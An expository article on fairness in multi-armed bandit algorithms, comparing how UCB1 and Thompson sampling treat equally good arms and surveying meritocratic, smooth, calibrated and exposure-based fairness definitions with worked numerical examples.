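# Fairness to Arms and Individuals in Bandit Algorithms, and the Use of Overlapping Confidence Intervals

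## How a bandit algorithm chooses, and whom its choices affect

A bandit algorithm learns which of several options is best by repeatedly picking one, recording how well it did, and using the record to make the next choice. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of machines, each with its own unknown payout rate, can find the best one only by playing them. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists uses including medical trials, web search, pricing, advertising and assigning tasks to crowdworkers.

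Researchers have mostly judged these algorithms by the total reward they collect. That standard doesn't measure fairness, which matters when the options are people or businesses who want to be chosen, or when each choice decides what a particular person gets. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) introduced the study of fairness in bandit problems, motivated by cases such as lending and college admission. Its algorithm uses confidence intervals, the ranges in which the options' true values plausibly lie, and gives two options the same chance of being chosen while their intervals overlap.

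### Arms, rounds and regret

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among K options, called *arms*. An arm might be a drug, a headline, a seller or a loan applicant. In each of T *rounds*, the algorithm chooses ("pulls") one arm and receives a *reward* between 0 and 1. For a drug, the reward might be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Each arm has a fixed average reward, its *mean*, which nobody knows at the start, and individual rewards vary randomly around it.

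The algorithm receives only the reward of the arm it chooses. A doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns how that patient would have done on drug B, whereas an investor who buys one stock can still look up how the others did. So the algorithm gets no new data on an arm while it chooses others.

This is why an algorithm has to *explore*, that is, to try arms that do not currently look best. The greedy algorithm instead always chooses the arm with the highest estimate so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates it on three arms with means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with every estimate starting at 0.5. Suppose the algorithm tries the worst arm first and gets two successes. That arm's estimate is now above 0.5 while the other two are still at 0.5, so the algorithm chooses the worst arm again. With more pulls, its estimate settles near 0.7. Unless an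 early run of failures lowers it below 0.5, the algorithm never tries the better arms.

*Regret* measures what such mistakes cost. Write M for the mean of the best arm, μ(a) for the mean of arm a, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the arms that the algorithm chooses in rounds 1, 2 and so on. Then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = M × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

The first term is what the best arm would earn on average over T rounds, and the bracket is what the algorithm's own choices earn on average. Their difference also equals each arm's gap (how far its mean falls short of M) times the number of times the algorithm chose that arm, summed over all arms. A greedy algorithm stuck on the 0.7 arm loses 0.2 per round, or 200 over a thousand rounds.

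Setting aside a fixed share of rounds for random tries keeps the algorithm from getting stuck, but regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, because the random tries never stop. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that simple algorithms can limit this growth to the logarithm of T. Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that no slower growth is possible. But regret depends only on gaps, and an arm exactly as good as the best one has a gap of zero, so an algorithm can neglect that arm entirely and still have low regret.

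### Confidence intervals

Suppose an arm has succeeded in 50 of 100 pulls. Its average is 0.5, and the question is how far the true mean might be from that. A standard result, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, gives an answer for any rewards between 0 and 1: after n independent pulls, the probability that the average misses the true mean by r or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nr²). Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

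r = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For n = 100 the half-width is about 0.14, so the 95% *confidence interval* around a sample mean of 0.5 runs from 0.36 to 0.64. Intervals computed this way contain the true mean at least 95% of the time. The width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many pulls.

A bandit algorithm needs a confidence level higher than 95%, because it uses every arm's interval in every round, and a 5% error rate would produce many wrong intervals over thousands of rounds. The number of pulls also depends on earlier rewards. For example, an algorithm that drops an arm after two failures has a tiny sample of that arm only when the sample happens to be bad. Slivkins deals with both problems by requiring the intervals to hold for all arms and all possible pull counts at once. With r = √(2 ln T / n), each interval fails with probability at most 2/T⁴. There are at most T arms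 and T pull counts, so the chance that any interval ever fails is at most 2/T². For 10,000 rounds, that is two in a hundred million, and the intervals are about three times as wide as 95% intervals.

| Pulls of the arm | Half-width of a single 95% interval | Half-width when all intervals must hold over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,600 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

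With 25 pulls, the stricter interval covers almost every possible mean, so it is nearly useless, including for any rule that waits for intervals to separate.

### UCB1 and Thompson sampling on the same two arms

UCB1, the best-known rule of Auer and colleagues, belongs to a family named after the *upper confidence bound*, the top end of an arm's interval. It tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the highest upper bound, average + r. An arm's upper bound can be high because its average is high or because its interval is wide. In the second case, the arm is worth pulling for the information.

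Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses probabilities instead of bounds. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the arm's mean, usually called a belief. When rewards are just success or failure, a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the standard version. Every arm starts at Beta(1, 1), under which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. The mean of the belief is α/(α + β), and the belief narrows as the two counts grow. In each round, the algorithm draws one random number from each arm's belief and chooses the arm with the highest draw.

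In a hypothetical trial of two drugs, planned for 10,000 patients, 500 have been treated so far. Drug A has cured 240 of 400 and drug B 50 of 100.

UCB1 first computes the upper bounds. For A the average is 0.60 and r is 0.21, which makes 0.81. For B they are 0.50 and 0.43, which makes 0.93. So the next patient gets drug B, although A has the better record. Say this patient does not recover. B's average slips to 0.495 and its upper bound to 0.92, still well ahead of A, and the patient after that gets B too. If B goes on curing half its patients, UCB1 will stay with it for some 85 patients before the two bounds meet. (The original formula of Auer and colleagues has the logarithm of the rounds played so far where Slivkins has ln T. That gives 0.78 for A and 0.85 for B, hence the same choice by a smaller margin.)

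Thompson sampling starts from the beliefs Beta(241, 161) for A and Beta(51, 51) for B. These centre on 0.60 and 0.50, and the belief about B is about twice as spread out. If the algorithm draws 0.59 for A and 0.54 for B, the patient gets drug A. If the patient then recovers, the belief about A becomes Beta(242, 161) and the belief about B does not change. A different pair of draws could have led the algorithm to choose B, but B's draw is higher than A's only about 3.5% of the time.

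That 3.5% is B's *selection probability*, the chance that the algorithm chooses it in this round given everything seen so far. Under Thompson sampling, an arm's selection probability equals the probability, on current beliefs, that the arm is the best one. Under UCB1, it is 1 for the arm with the highest bound and 0 for the rest, ties aside. On the same data, UCB1 therefore chooses drug B with certainty, while Thompson sampling chooses it with probability 3.5%, and both rules perform well by the standard of regret.

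Much of the contrast comes from how cautious UCB1's intervals are. Thompson sampling does explore arms it has little data on. In an example from Russo and colleagues, two of three arms have had 1,000 pulls each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five pulls and two successes. Thompson sampling selects them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms both have a success rate of 0.4, but of these two, only the third might still turn out to be the best.

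### Contexts, and the two parties a choice can affect

In this simple model, a drug has one success rate for everybody. A lender's problem is more complicated because applicants differ and the lender reads each application before deciding. The information available to the algorithm before a choice is called the *context*. In the model of Joseph and colleagues, each round brings one applicant from each of several populations. The arms are the populations, and each has its own unknown function that turns an application into an expected reward, such as the probability of repayment. The functions can differ because the same fact can mean different things in different groups. For example, a test score may deserve less weight among wealthy students who pay for tutors. The algorithm has to learn these functions instead of single means, and it still learns only from the loans it makes. Regret in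 a round is the gap between the highest expected reward among the applicants and the expected reward of the applicant who got the loan.

In the lending case, the algorithm's choices also affect the arms themselves. If an algorithm abandons a drug that is just as good as its rival, no patient is worse off, and a regret of zero describes the situation correctly. If it passes over a loan applicant who is just as good as another, regret is still zero, but the applicant has lost a loan. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers similar arms, namely video creators, sellers, advertisers and workers on platforms where exposure is scarce and valuable. It points out that standard bandit algorithms do not have to base their preferences on the arms' true rewards, so uncertainty alone can lead to unequal exposure. Job applicants can also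 be arms. The UCB algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) scores each applicant by estimated quality plus a bonus for uncertainty, which helps applicants about whom the firm has little data.

An arm stands to lose its selection probability. Researchers have proposed several competing definitions of what fairness then requires.

*Users* are the people on whom the rounds fall: the patient who gets the drug, the viewer who gets the video. They care about the reward in their own round. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, treat every round as a different user and object that average regret can hide large disparities between them. A total regret of 10 might mean that a hundred patients each had a chance of recovery 0.1 lower than the best drug would have given them. It might also mean that ten patients got a drug that never works while the best drug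 always does. The sum is the same, and few people would think the two trials equally acceptable. Online tutoring is a case where only the users matter. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes bandit policies that pick which kind of assistance a student gets on a question. It makes no difference to a hint whether anyone uses it, but the student may learn less from a poor one. (The policies in that paper come from offline optimization; live adaptive sampling is a possible extension.)

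On a video platform, the interests of creators and viewers can conflict. A new creator with few views benefits when the algorithm shows their video to more people, since that is the only way to build a record. But if the video is dull, the viewers who are shown it are worse off. Lending has no separate group like the viewers. The applicants are the arms, and the lender loses the reward when a loan goes bad.

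## How UCB and Thompson sampling can neglect a good arm

Unlike the greedy algorithm, UCB1 and Thompson sampling explore, and over a long enough run both find the best arm. But how often they try an arm depends on the rewards it has already given, so if an arm's early rewards are low by chance, they try it less often and take longer to correct their estimate of it.

### An unlucky start, step by step

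Suppose arms A and B both succeed half the time, and Thompson sampling has pulled each of them four times. A has succeeded twice, while B has failed all four times, which happens with probability 1/16. The posteriors are now Beta(3, 3) for A and Beta(1, 5) for B, so Thompson sampling selects B next with probability 1/12, or about 8.3%.

While B goes unpulled, A gets nearly all the pulls. Suppose A reaches 50 successes in 100 pulls, so that its belief is Beta(51, 51). B's selection probability has then dropped to 3.4%, even though the algorithm has learned nothing new about B, because the narrower belief about A rarely produces a draw low enough for B to beat. If A keeps succeeding half the time, B's probability approaches 1/32, which means an average wait of 32 rounds for one more pull.

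That pull has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, B's selection probability rises to about 11%, and the next pull comes about nine rounds later. If it fails, the probability falls to 1.6%, and the next pull comes about 64 rounds later. Bad records therefore last longer than good ones, because the algorithm pulls arms with bad records less often.

UCB1 treats the same eight pulls differently. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the half-width r after four pulls is 2.15, so the upper bounds are 2.65 for A and 2.15 for B. These bounds are useless as estimates, since no mean can exceed 1, but UCB1 only needs their order, because it pulls the arm with the higher bound. Each pull of A lowers A's bound and leaves B's unchanged. After three or four more pulls of A, B's bound is higher, and UCB1 pulls B again.

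### Averages that come out too low

The loop biases the data. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that an arm's average reward after a fixed number of rounds is, on average, below its true mean. Their proof needs two conditions. First, if the algorithm would pull an arm with a given record, it would also pull that arm with a better record. Second, when the algorithm doesn't pull an arm, that arm's record doesn't affect which other arm it pulls. The greedy algorithm, UCB-type rules and common forms of Thompson sampling all meet both conditions.

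Their smallest example has three rounds. A greedy algorithm pulls each of two arms once and gives the third pull to the arm with the higher reward, or to arm 1 if they tie. With both true means at 0.5, four cases are equally likely:

| First reward of arm 1 | First reward of arm 2 | Third pull goes to | Expected final average of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | arm 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | arm 1 | 0.75 |
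| 0 | 0 | arm 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | arm 2 | 0 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, which is 0.0625 too low. If arm 1 had also received a second pull in the last case, the entry there would be 0.25 and the mean would be exactly 0.5. The entire bias therefore comes from the one case in which arm 1 gets a low first reward and is not pulled again. For other true means μ₁ and μ₂, the bias is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for arm 1 and −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for arm 2, so the better arm does not always have the smaller bias.

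Nie and colleagues also simulated 500 rounds with three arms whose means were 2, 1.5 and 1. The sample averages of all three arms were biased downwards. Under a UCB-type algorithm the best arm's bias soon shrank towards zero, while under the greedy algorithm it levelled off, because in some runs the greedy algorithm stops pulling the best arm for good.

How large the bias is depends on how strongly an arm's average and its number of pulls move together. Write N for the arm's number of pulls. Each pull adds the true mean μ on average, so the expected total reward is μ × E[N], even when N depends on earlier rewards. The total is also the average times N. Rearranging gives

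bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N]

In the three-round example the covariance is 0.109 and the expected number of pulls is 1.75, which gives −0.0625 again. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, proved this formula for experiments whose stopping time depends on the data. They also objected that the earlier title misleads practitioners, because the bias is certain to be negative only for an arm and a stopping time fixed in advance. If an experimenter alternates between two arms and stops at the first success of arm 1, which succeeds half the time, the expected average of arm 1 at that point is 0.69. Picking the arm with the best record also pushes its average up. For lil'UCB, a UCB-type algorithm that looks for the best arm and stops when it has found one, Shin and colleagues proved that the average of the arm it reports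 is always biased upwards.

This can disadvantage an arm that the algorithm passed over in two ways in the final report, because its own average is likely to be too low and the winner's may be too high. The wide intervals from the previous section remain valid despite the bias because they hold for all pull counts at once, a guarantee that ordinary 95% intervals lack.

### How long a good arm can stay buried

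Algorithms with very low average regret are surprisingly prone to neglecting a good arm. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound, including its constant. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a variant of UCB with tighter intervals, are in this class, but UCB1 is not, because it explores more than the bound requires. For many kinds of continuous rewards, the probability that such an algorithm's regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, even when x is a sizeable share of all rounds. Doubling x therefore roughly halves the probability, whereas under a normal distribution the probability would fall far more.

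UCB and Thompson sampling give an arm that looks inferior only some multiple of ln T pulls in T rounds, and ln T is about 9 for ten thousand rounds and 14 for a million. That many unusually low rewards are therefore enough to make them neglect the best arm. The probability of n such rewards falls exponentially in n, so when n is proportional to ln T, it falls only as a power of T. For an inferior arm to keep looking best by luck, it would need a number of unusually high rewards proportional to T, which is far less likely. Fan and Glynn also confirm that in runs with large regret, the averages of the inferior arms are still close to their true means, while the estimate of the best arm is wrong.

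When rewards are only success or failure, the tail is somewhat lighter. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability falls as x to the power −1.32 under their formula for KL-UCB. With 0.51 and 0.5 the exponent is −1.03, so the tail is barely lighter when the two arms are close. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, obtained matching results for a more general algorithm and for rewards that take any finite set of values. They say such events matter most in clinical trials, where a run with large regret may put many patients on the worse treatment.

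More exploration makes large losses less likely. Fan and Glynn show that a UCB algorithm which explores 1 + b times as much has a tail exponent of −(1 + b) or lower. Doubling the exploration therefore cuts the chance of a loss of size x from about 1/x to about 1/x² or less, but it also doubles the number of people who get an inferior arm in an ordinary run.

### Two identical arms

The discussion so far concerns regret, which is zero when two arms are equally good. In that case the algorithms differ most in how they divide the pulls. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated two arms with the same success rate over 10,000 pulls, and repeated this 20,000 times. Under UCB1, arm 1's share of the pulls clustered around one half. Under Thompson sampling, it ranged from almost none to almost all.

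UCB1 splits the pulls evenly because it always pulls the arm with the higher upper bound, which lowers that bound, and so it keeps the two bounds nearly level. If the better arm has an advantage of Δ and receives a share λ of T rounds, setting the two bounds equal gives

1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = Δ × √(T / (2 ln T))

Kalvit and Zeevi proved that the share converges to this value. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives 50% at a gap of zero, 58% at 0.01, 72% at 0.03 and 91% at 0.1. It is exact only in the limit, and convergence is so slow that the simulated shares were still visibly scattered after 10,000 pulls. Kalvit and Zeevi also proved that, with more than two arms, the best arms share the pulls equally if all the arms are tied or the best ones are clearly ahead of the rest, as long as the exploration bonus is large enough.

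Some UCB-type rules, however, have pull counts that do not settle to predictable values. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) proves this for the MOSS family, whose worst-case regret grows at the lowest possible rate, unlike that of UCB1.

For Thompson sampling, Kalvit and Zeevi proved two extreme cases, which show where the imbalance comes from. In one of them every pull of either arm succeeds. After n₁ pulls of arm 1 and n₂ pulls of arm 2, the beliefs are Beta(n₁ + 1, 1) and Beta(n₂ + 1, 1). A draw from Beta(a, 1) has the same distribution as the largest of a random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. So comparing a draw from Beta(a, 1) with one from Beta(b, 1) amounts to asking which group holds the largest of a + b such numbers. All of them are equally likely to be the largest, so the first group holds it with probability a/(a + b). Arm 1's selection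 probability is therefore

(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2)

The arm with more pulls is more likely to get the next one. This is the same process as drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and returning each ball with another of the same colour. Any particular sequence of n rounds with k pulls of arm 1 has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that arm 1 gets k pulls is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 10,000 rounds, arm 1 is as likely to have had 12 pulls as 5,000. In about one run in ten, one of the two arms ends up with less than 5% of the pulls.

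In the other extreme case, every pull fails. The beliefs are then Beta(1, n₁ + 1) and Beta(1, n₂ + 1), and a draw from Beta(1, b) has the same distribution as the smallest of b independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 when the smallest of all n₁ + n₂ + 2 numbers belongs to arm 2, which has probability (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). The arm with fewer pulls is therefore the more likely choice, and each arm's share of the pulls converges to one half.

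Rewards are deterministic in both cases. With perfect arms, the imbalance starts from the algorithm's random draws, and the algorithm then favors arms with longer records of successes. An arm can therefore lose nearly all its pulls to another even though neither has ever failed. The theorem covers only success rates of exactly 0 and 1, but in the simulations the distribution of shares flattened quickly as the common success rate moved away from 0.

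Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, answered the general question for the algorithm with normal (bell-curve) beliefs. An arm's pull count approaches a predictable number if the arm is inferior or the only best arm. When several arms tie for best, their shares of the pulls stay random no matter how long the algorithm runs, and the distribution of those shares depends only on how many arms are tied.

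Thompson sampling gives each of two identical arms half of the pulls in expectation, but in a single run one of them can get almost none. Kalvit and Zeevi mention platforms that route similar tasks to a pool of workers. Similar workers on such a platform would expect similar amounts of work in the run that actually takes place, and an equal average over all possible runs does not guarantee that.

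### Stable Thompson Sampling

Statisticians call an algorithm *stable*, a notion from Lai and Wei (1982), if each arm's pull count, divided by some fixed number that depends on the problem and the length of the run, approaches 1. UCB1 is stable in this sense, and Thompson sampling with tied arms is not. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, show why in a formula. Take two arms with equal means, rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and normal beliefs with variance 1/n after n pulls. After t rounds, arm 1's selection probability is

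Φ( √(N₂/t) × W₁ − √(N₁/t) × W₂ )

Here N₁ and N₂ are the pull counts, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x, and W₁ and W₂ are the errors of the two averages, measured in standard errors. As data accumulate, the averages' errors and their standard errors shrink at the same rate, so W₁ and W₂ don't shrink. Suppose the pulls are evenly split, arm 1's average is one standard error too low, and arm 2's is exactly right. Arm 1's selection probability is then Φ(−0.71), or 24%, whether there have been a hundred rounds or a million.

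Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, proposed drawing the random number for each arm from a normal distribution with variance γ/n instead of 1/n, where γ is a factor above 1 that grows slowly with the length of the run. This divides the expression inside Φ by √γ. Their simulations used γ = 4 × (ln T)^0.4, which is about 9.7 for T = 10,000 rounds. With this factor, the unlucky arm in the example has a 41% chance of being selected instead of 24%.

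The proof requires γ to grow faster than ln ln T and more slowly than √(ln T). The lower limit comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. Under this law, the largest errors of an average over a long run are about √(2 ln ln T / n), and the inflated spread must grow faster than these errors. Under this condition on γ, if two arms tie for best, each gets half of the pulls in the limit. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best gets about 2γ ln T / Δ² pulls. The regret bound is at most γ times that of ordinary Thompson sampling, up to a constant factor.

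The original version of the paper covered two arms, and the revised version allows any number of arms as long as no more than two tie for best. Yan and Zhong removed that restriction and proved that all arms tied for best share the pulls equally. Their result also holds under much weaker conditions on the inflation factor γ, which must grow without limit but can do so arbitrarily slowly or almost as fast as T/(ln T)². An inferior arm then gets about 2γ ln(T/γ) / Δ² pulls. They proved a similar result for a method that doesn't change the variance but adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms with fewer pulls.

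The extra regret falls on users. Take two arms with a gap of 1 and rewards with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling chooses the worse arm about 18 times by the large-T formula, compared with about 135 times with γ = 9.7. A slower-growing factor would add less regret, but the theorems describe the limit of very long runs, and a small factor may have little effect in a short one. Yan and Zhong simulated six arms, three of them tied for best. With weak inflation, the tied arms' shares still varied considerably from run to run, and the usual 95% confidence interval could contain the true mean in fewer than 95% of runs. A factor of (1 + ln ln T)² brought the coverage close to 95%, and larger factors mostly added regret.

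Both papers are mainly about valid statistics. If an algorithm is stable, ordinary confidence intervals work for its data without correction. Halder and colleagues found that under standard Thompson sampling with two equal arms, these intervals contain the true mean too rarely. The same result includes equal long-run shares for tied arms, but their selection probabilities can still differ in a given round. In the example, they were 41% and 59%.

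### When UCB prefers the arm it knows less about

UCB1 favours uncertain arms, which protects an arm with unlucky results but can be unfair to one with a long and accurate record. In the earlier drug trial, it chose the less-tested drug B over drug A, which had the better record. If the arms are people, some of them lose out because the algorithm has more data on them.

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whom this harms. In each round of their simulation, one applicant arrives from each of two groups, and the algorithm picks the one whose predicted quality has the higher upper confidence bound. Each applicant has two features, x and y, between −1 and 1. Quality equals x in group 1 and the average of x and y in group 2. The algorithm has to learn both rules from the applicants it picks, whose rewards equal their quality plus random noise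 with a standard deviation of 1.

Group 1 has a majority (90%) whose two features are identical and a minority (10%) whose features differ. Quality has the same distribution in both subgroups, so merit gives no reason to treat them differently. But because the two features are always equal in the majority, it is impossible to tell from majority data which one matters. This doesn't affect the prediction for a majority applicant with features (0.8, 0.8), but it greatly affects the prediction for a minority applicant with features (0.8, −0.2). Both applicants have quality 0.8, but the minority applicant's confidence interval is wider, so its upper end tends to be higher and that applicant is more likely to win against the rival from group 2.

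To measure the effect, Joseph and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the algorithm picked the worse applicant. In such a round, the algorithm wrongs the better applicant and benefits the worse one. A subgroup's *discrimination index* is the number of rounds in which the algorithm wronged a member, divided by the number in which it wronged or benefited one. An index of one half means that the subgroup's members lost from the algorithm's mistakes as often as they gained.

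In a million runs of the simulation, each 25 rounds long, the algorithm's suboptimal choices were nearly 7 times more likely to wrong a majority member of group 1 than a minority member. Overall, 59.6% of the suboptimal choices wronged group 1 and 40.4% wronged group 2. The paper's own interval-chaining algorithm, which gives applicants equal chances while their intervals overlap, showed no such pattern between the subgroups.

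The authors built this example to show the effect clearly, and with so much noise, 25 rounds cover only the earliest stage of learning, so the factor of 7 does not indicate how large the effect would be in a real lending system. The example does show that an algorithm can spread its mistakes unevenly even if it was not designed to discriminate. Here the majority was disadvantaged because the algorithm had more relevant data about them. The bonus for uncertainty does not depend on merit, so an applicant can lose to a less qualified one merely because the algorithm can predict the better applicant's quality more precisely.

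## What it means to treat arms fairly

UCB1 can pass over the better of two applicants because it has more data on that applicant, and Thompson sampling can leave one of two identical arms with almost no pulls. To call either result unfair, we need a standard for how an arm's selection probability should depend on its quality. Researchers have proposed several standards, and they conflict even when every arm's quality is known.

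*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows the differences. Arm 1 always pays 1. Arm 2 pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The means are 1 and 0.8, so arm 1 is better on average, but arm 2 pays more in 40% of rounds. (Halving all the rewards would bring them back into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any result.) Here π(a) is the probability of selecting arm a in a given round, and μ(a) is the arm's mean reward.

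### Equal shares

The simplest rule gives every one of the K arms the same probability in every round:

π(a) = 1/K

In the example, the algorithm chooses each arm with probability 50%, so the average reward is 0.9 instead of the 1 that arm 1 alone would give. Bad luck cannot lower an arm's chance of being chosen under this rule, but the algorithm ignores the rewards it observes, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

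Liu and colleagues see equal shares as the bandit version of statistical parity (also called demographic parity), a criterion from classification research that requires the same average score or acceptance rate for every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two reasons to reject it. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at the same rate. And if the groups repay at different rates, it forbids lending to exactly the applicants who would repay. The second reason also applies to arms, because an algorithm that knew arm 2 never gave a reward would still have to choose it half the time.

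### Meritocratic fairness

Joseph and colleagues proposed a rule that lets the algorithm act on what it learns. An algorithm is δ-fair if, whatever the arms' reward distributions are, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all rounds and all pairs of arms i and j:

π(i) > π(j) only if μ(i) > μ(j)

The algorithm may choose one arm with higher probability than another only if the first arm's true mean is higher. Two arms with equal means must therefore be chosen with equal probability. A better arm's probability may be higher than a worse arm's or equal to it, but never lower.

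The failure probability δ applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may favor a worse or equal arm in at most one run out of twenty, but nothing limits how often it does so in such a run. Some allowance for failure is unavoidable because any finite set of rewards can make a worse arm look better.

The standard algorithms break this rule almost at once. Suppose two arms both succeed half the time. Unless UCB1 makes its first choice by a fair coin flip, it already favors one of two equal arms. Thompson sampling starts with equal probabilities, but a success in round 1 raises the probability of choosing the same arm again to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. So it breaks the rule in round 2 of every run. The rule applies to the probabilities given everything seen so far, so choosing the arms equally often on average does not satisfy it.

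When the algorithm sees a context before choosing, an arm's merit is its expected reward in that context. Zhang and Wang require the ordering to hold for every context that could occur, including those not yet seen. They are concerned that an algorithm could treat an arm unfairly in rare contexts without this showing up in averages or in the rounds that took place.

In *Meritocratic Fairness for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2018) call the rule *weakly* meritocratic because it forbids favoring a worse option but does not require favoring a better one. They present it as a minimal guarantee, necessary for fairness but not sufficient. They argue that it has to hold in every round because, if a small fraction of rounds were allowed to be unfair, all of those rounds could fall on one small population.

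In the two-arm example, an algorithm that is fair in this sense may choose arm 1 with any probability from 50% to 100%. It could always choose arm 1, or flip a fair coin in every round to choose between the arms.

### Equal treatment for equal arms only

Joseph and colleagues also mention a weaker rule:

π(i) = π(j) whenever μ(i) = μ(j)

If the means differ at all, the rule puts no limit on the probabilities. In the example, it would even allow an algorithm that always chose arm 2.

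While the algorithm is still learning, though, the weaker rule is nearly as strict as the full one. The guarantee must hold for all possible reward distributions, including those where the two means are equal. As long as the data are consistent with equal means, favoring either arm risks breaking the rule. Joseph and colleagues therefore say that all their results, including their lower bounds on regret, also hold for the weaker rule.

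### Smooth fairness and calibrated fairness

Liu and colleagues start from a principle that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. They count two arms as similar if their whole reward distributions are similar, and not just their means. *Smooth fairness* requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of arms,

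D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ ε₁ × D(r(i), r(j)) + ε₂

Here r(i) is the reward distribution of arm i, D is a measure of distance between distributions, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how strict the rule is. The left side compares two yes-or-no distributions, "arm i is chosen" and "arm j is chosen".

Liu and colleagues mostly use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the selection probabilities, this is the gap between π(i) and π(j). For two arms that succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5, the distance is 0.1. With ε₁ = 2, the value that their own algorithm achieves, and ε₂ = 0, the two selection probabilities may differ by at most 0.2. The rule limits only the size of the gap, so either arm, including the worse one, may be selected up to 60% of the time.

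In the example with arms 1 and 2, the same rule has no effect. A reward of exactly 1 has probability 1 for arm 1 and probability 0 for arm 2, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The rule therefore lets the selection probabilities differ by up to 2 × 1 = 2, but probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A stricter rule with ε₁ = 0.2 would keep both arms' selection probabilities between 40% and 60%. Liu and colleagues note that mixing in more uniformly random choices achieves any positive ε₁ but reduces the reward.

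The choice of distance affects which arms count as similar. Total variation depends only on whether two rewards are the same, not on how far apart they are, so an arm that always gives a reward of 1 and an arm that always gives 1.01 are as far apart as two arms can be. They would be close under a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the rewards would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

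*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the similarity principle to the people who arrive rather than to the arms, so two loan applicants with nearly identical files have nearly equal chances of approval.

Because smooth fairness allows a worse arm to come out ahead, Liu and colleagues add *calibrated fairness*:

π(a) = the probability that arm a would pay the most in this round, with ties broken at random

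In the example, arm 2 gives the higher reward when its reward is 2, which happens 40% of the time. Calibrated fairness therefore requires choosing arm 1 exactly 60% of the time and arm 2 exactly 40%, which gives an average reward of 0.92. For the arms with success rates 0.6 and 0.5, it requires 55% and 45%.

Thompson sampling is similar, but it chooses each arm with the probability that its *mean* is highest. As data accumulate, that probability approaches 1 for arm 1, so Thompson sampling almost stops choosing arm 2. The 40% under calibrated fairness never shrinks, because it comes from the randomness of the rewards.

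No algorithm can meet calibrated fairness exactly while it is still learning the distributions. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the shortfall with *fairness regret*, which adds up, over all arms and rounds, how far the probability of choosing an arm falls below the required probability. An algorithm that always chooses arm 1 falls short by 0.4 in each round, so its fairness regret over a thousand rounds is 400, although its ordinary regret is zero.

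### Exposure in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object to the "winner-takes-all" outcome of ordinary bandit algorithms. Their example is a website that promotes new music albums. The algorithm soon finds the album with the highest click-through rate and keeps showing it, even if others are almost as good, and their artists lose their audience. Wang and colleagues instead require

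π(a) = f(μ(a)) / [f(μ(1)) + … + f(μ(K))]

where f is a *merit function*, an increasing function with positive values that the designer chooses for the application. With f(μ) = μ, the example gives 1/1.8, or about 56%, for arm 1 and 44% for arm 2. The average reward is 0.91.

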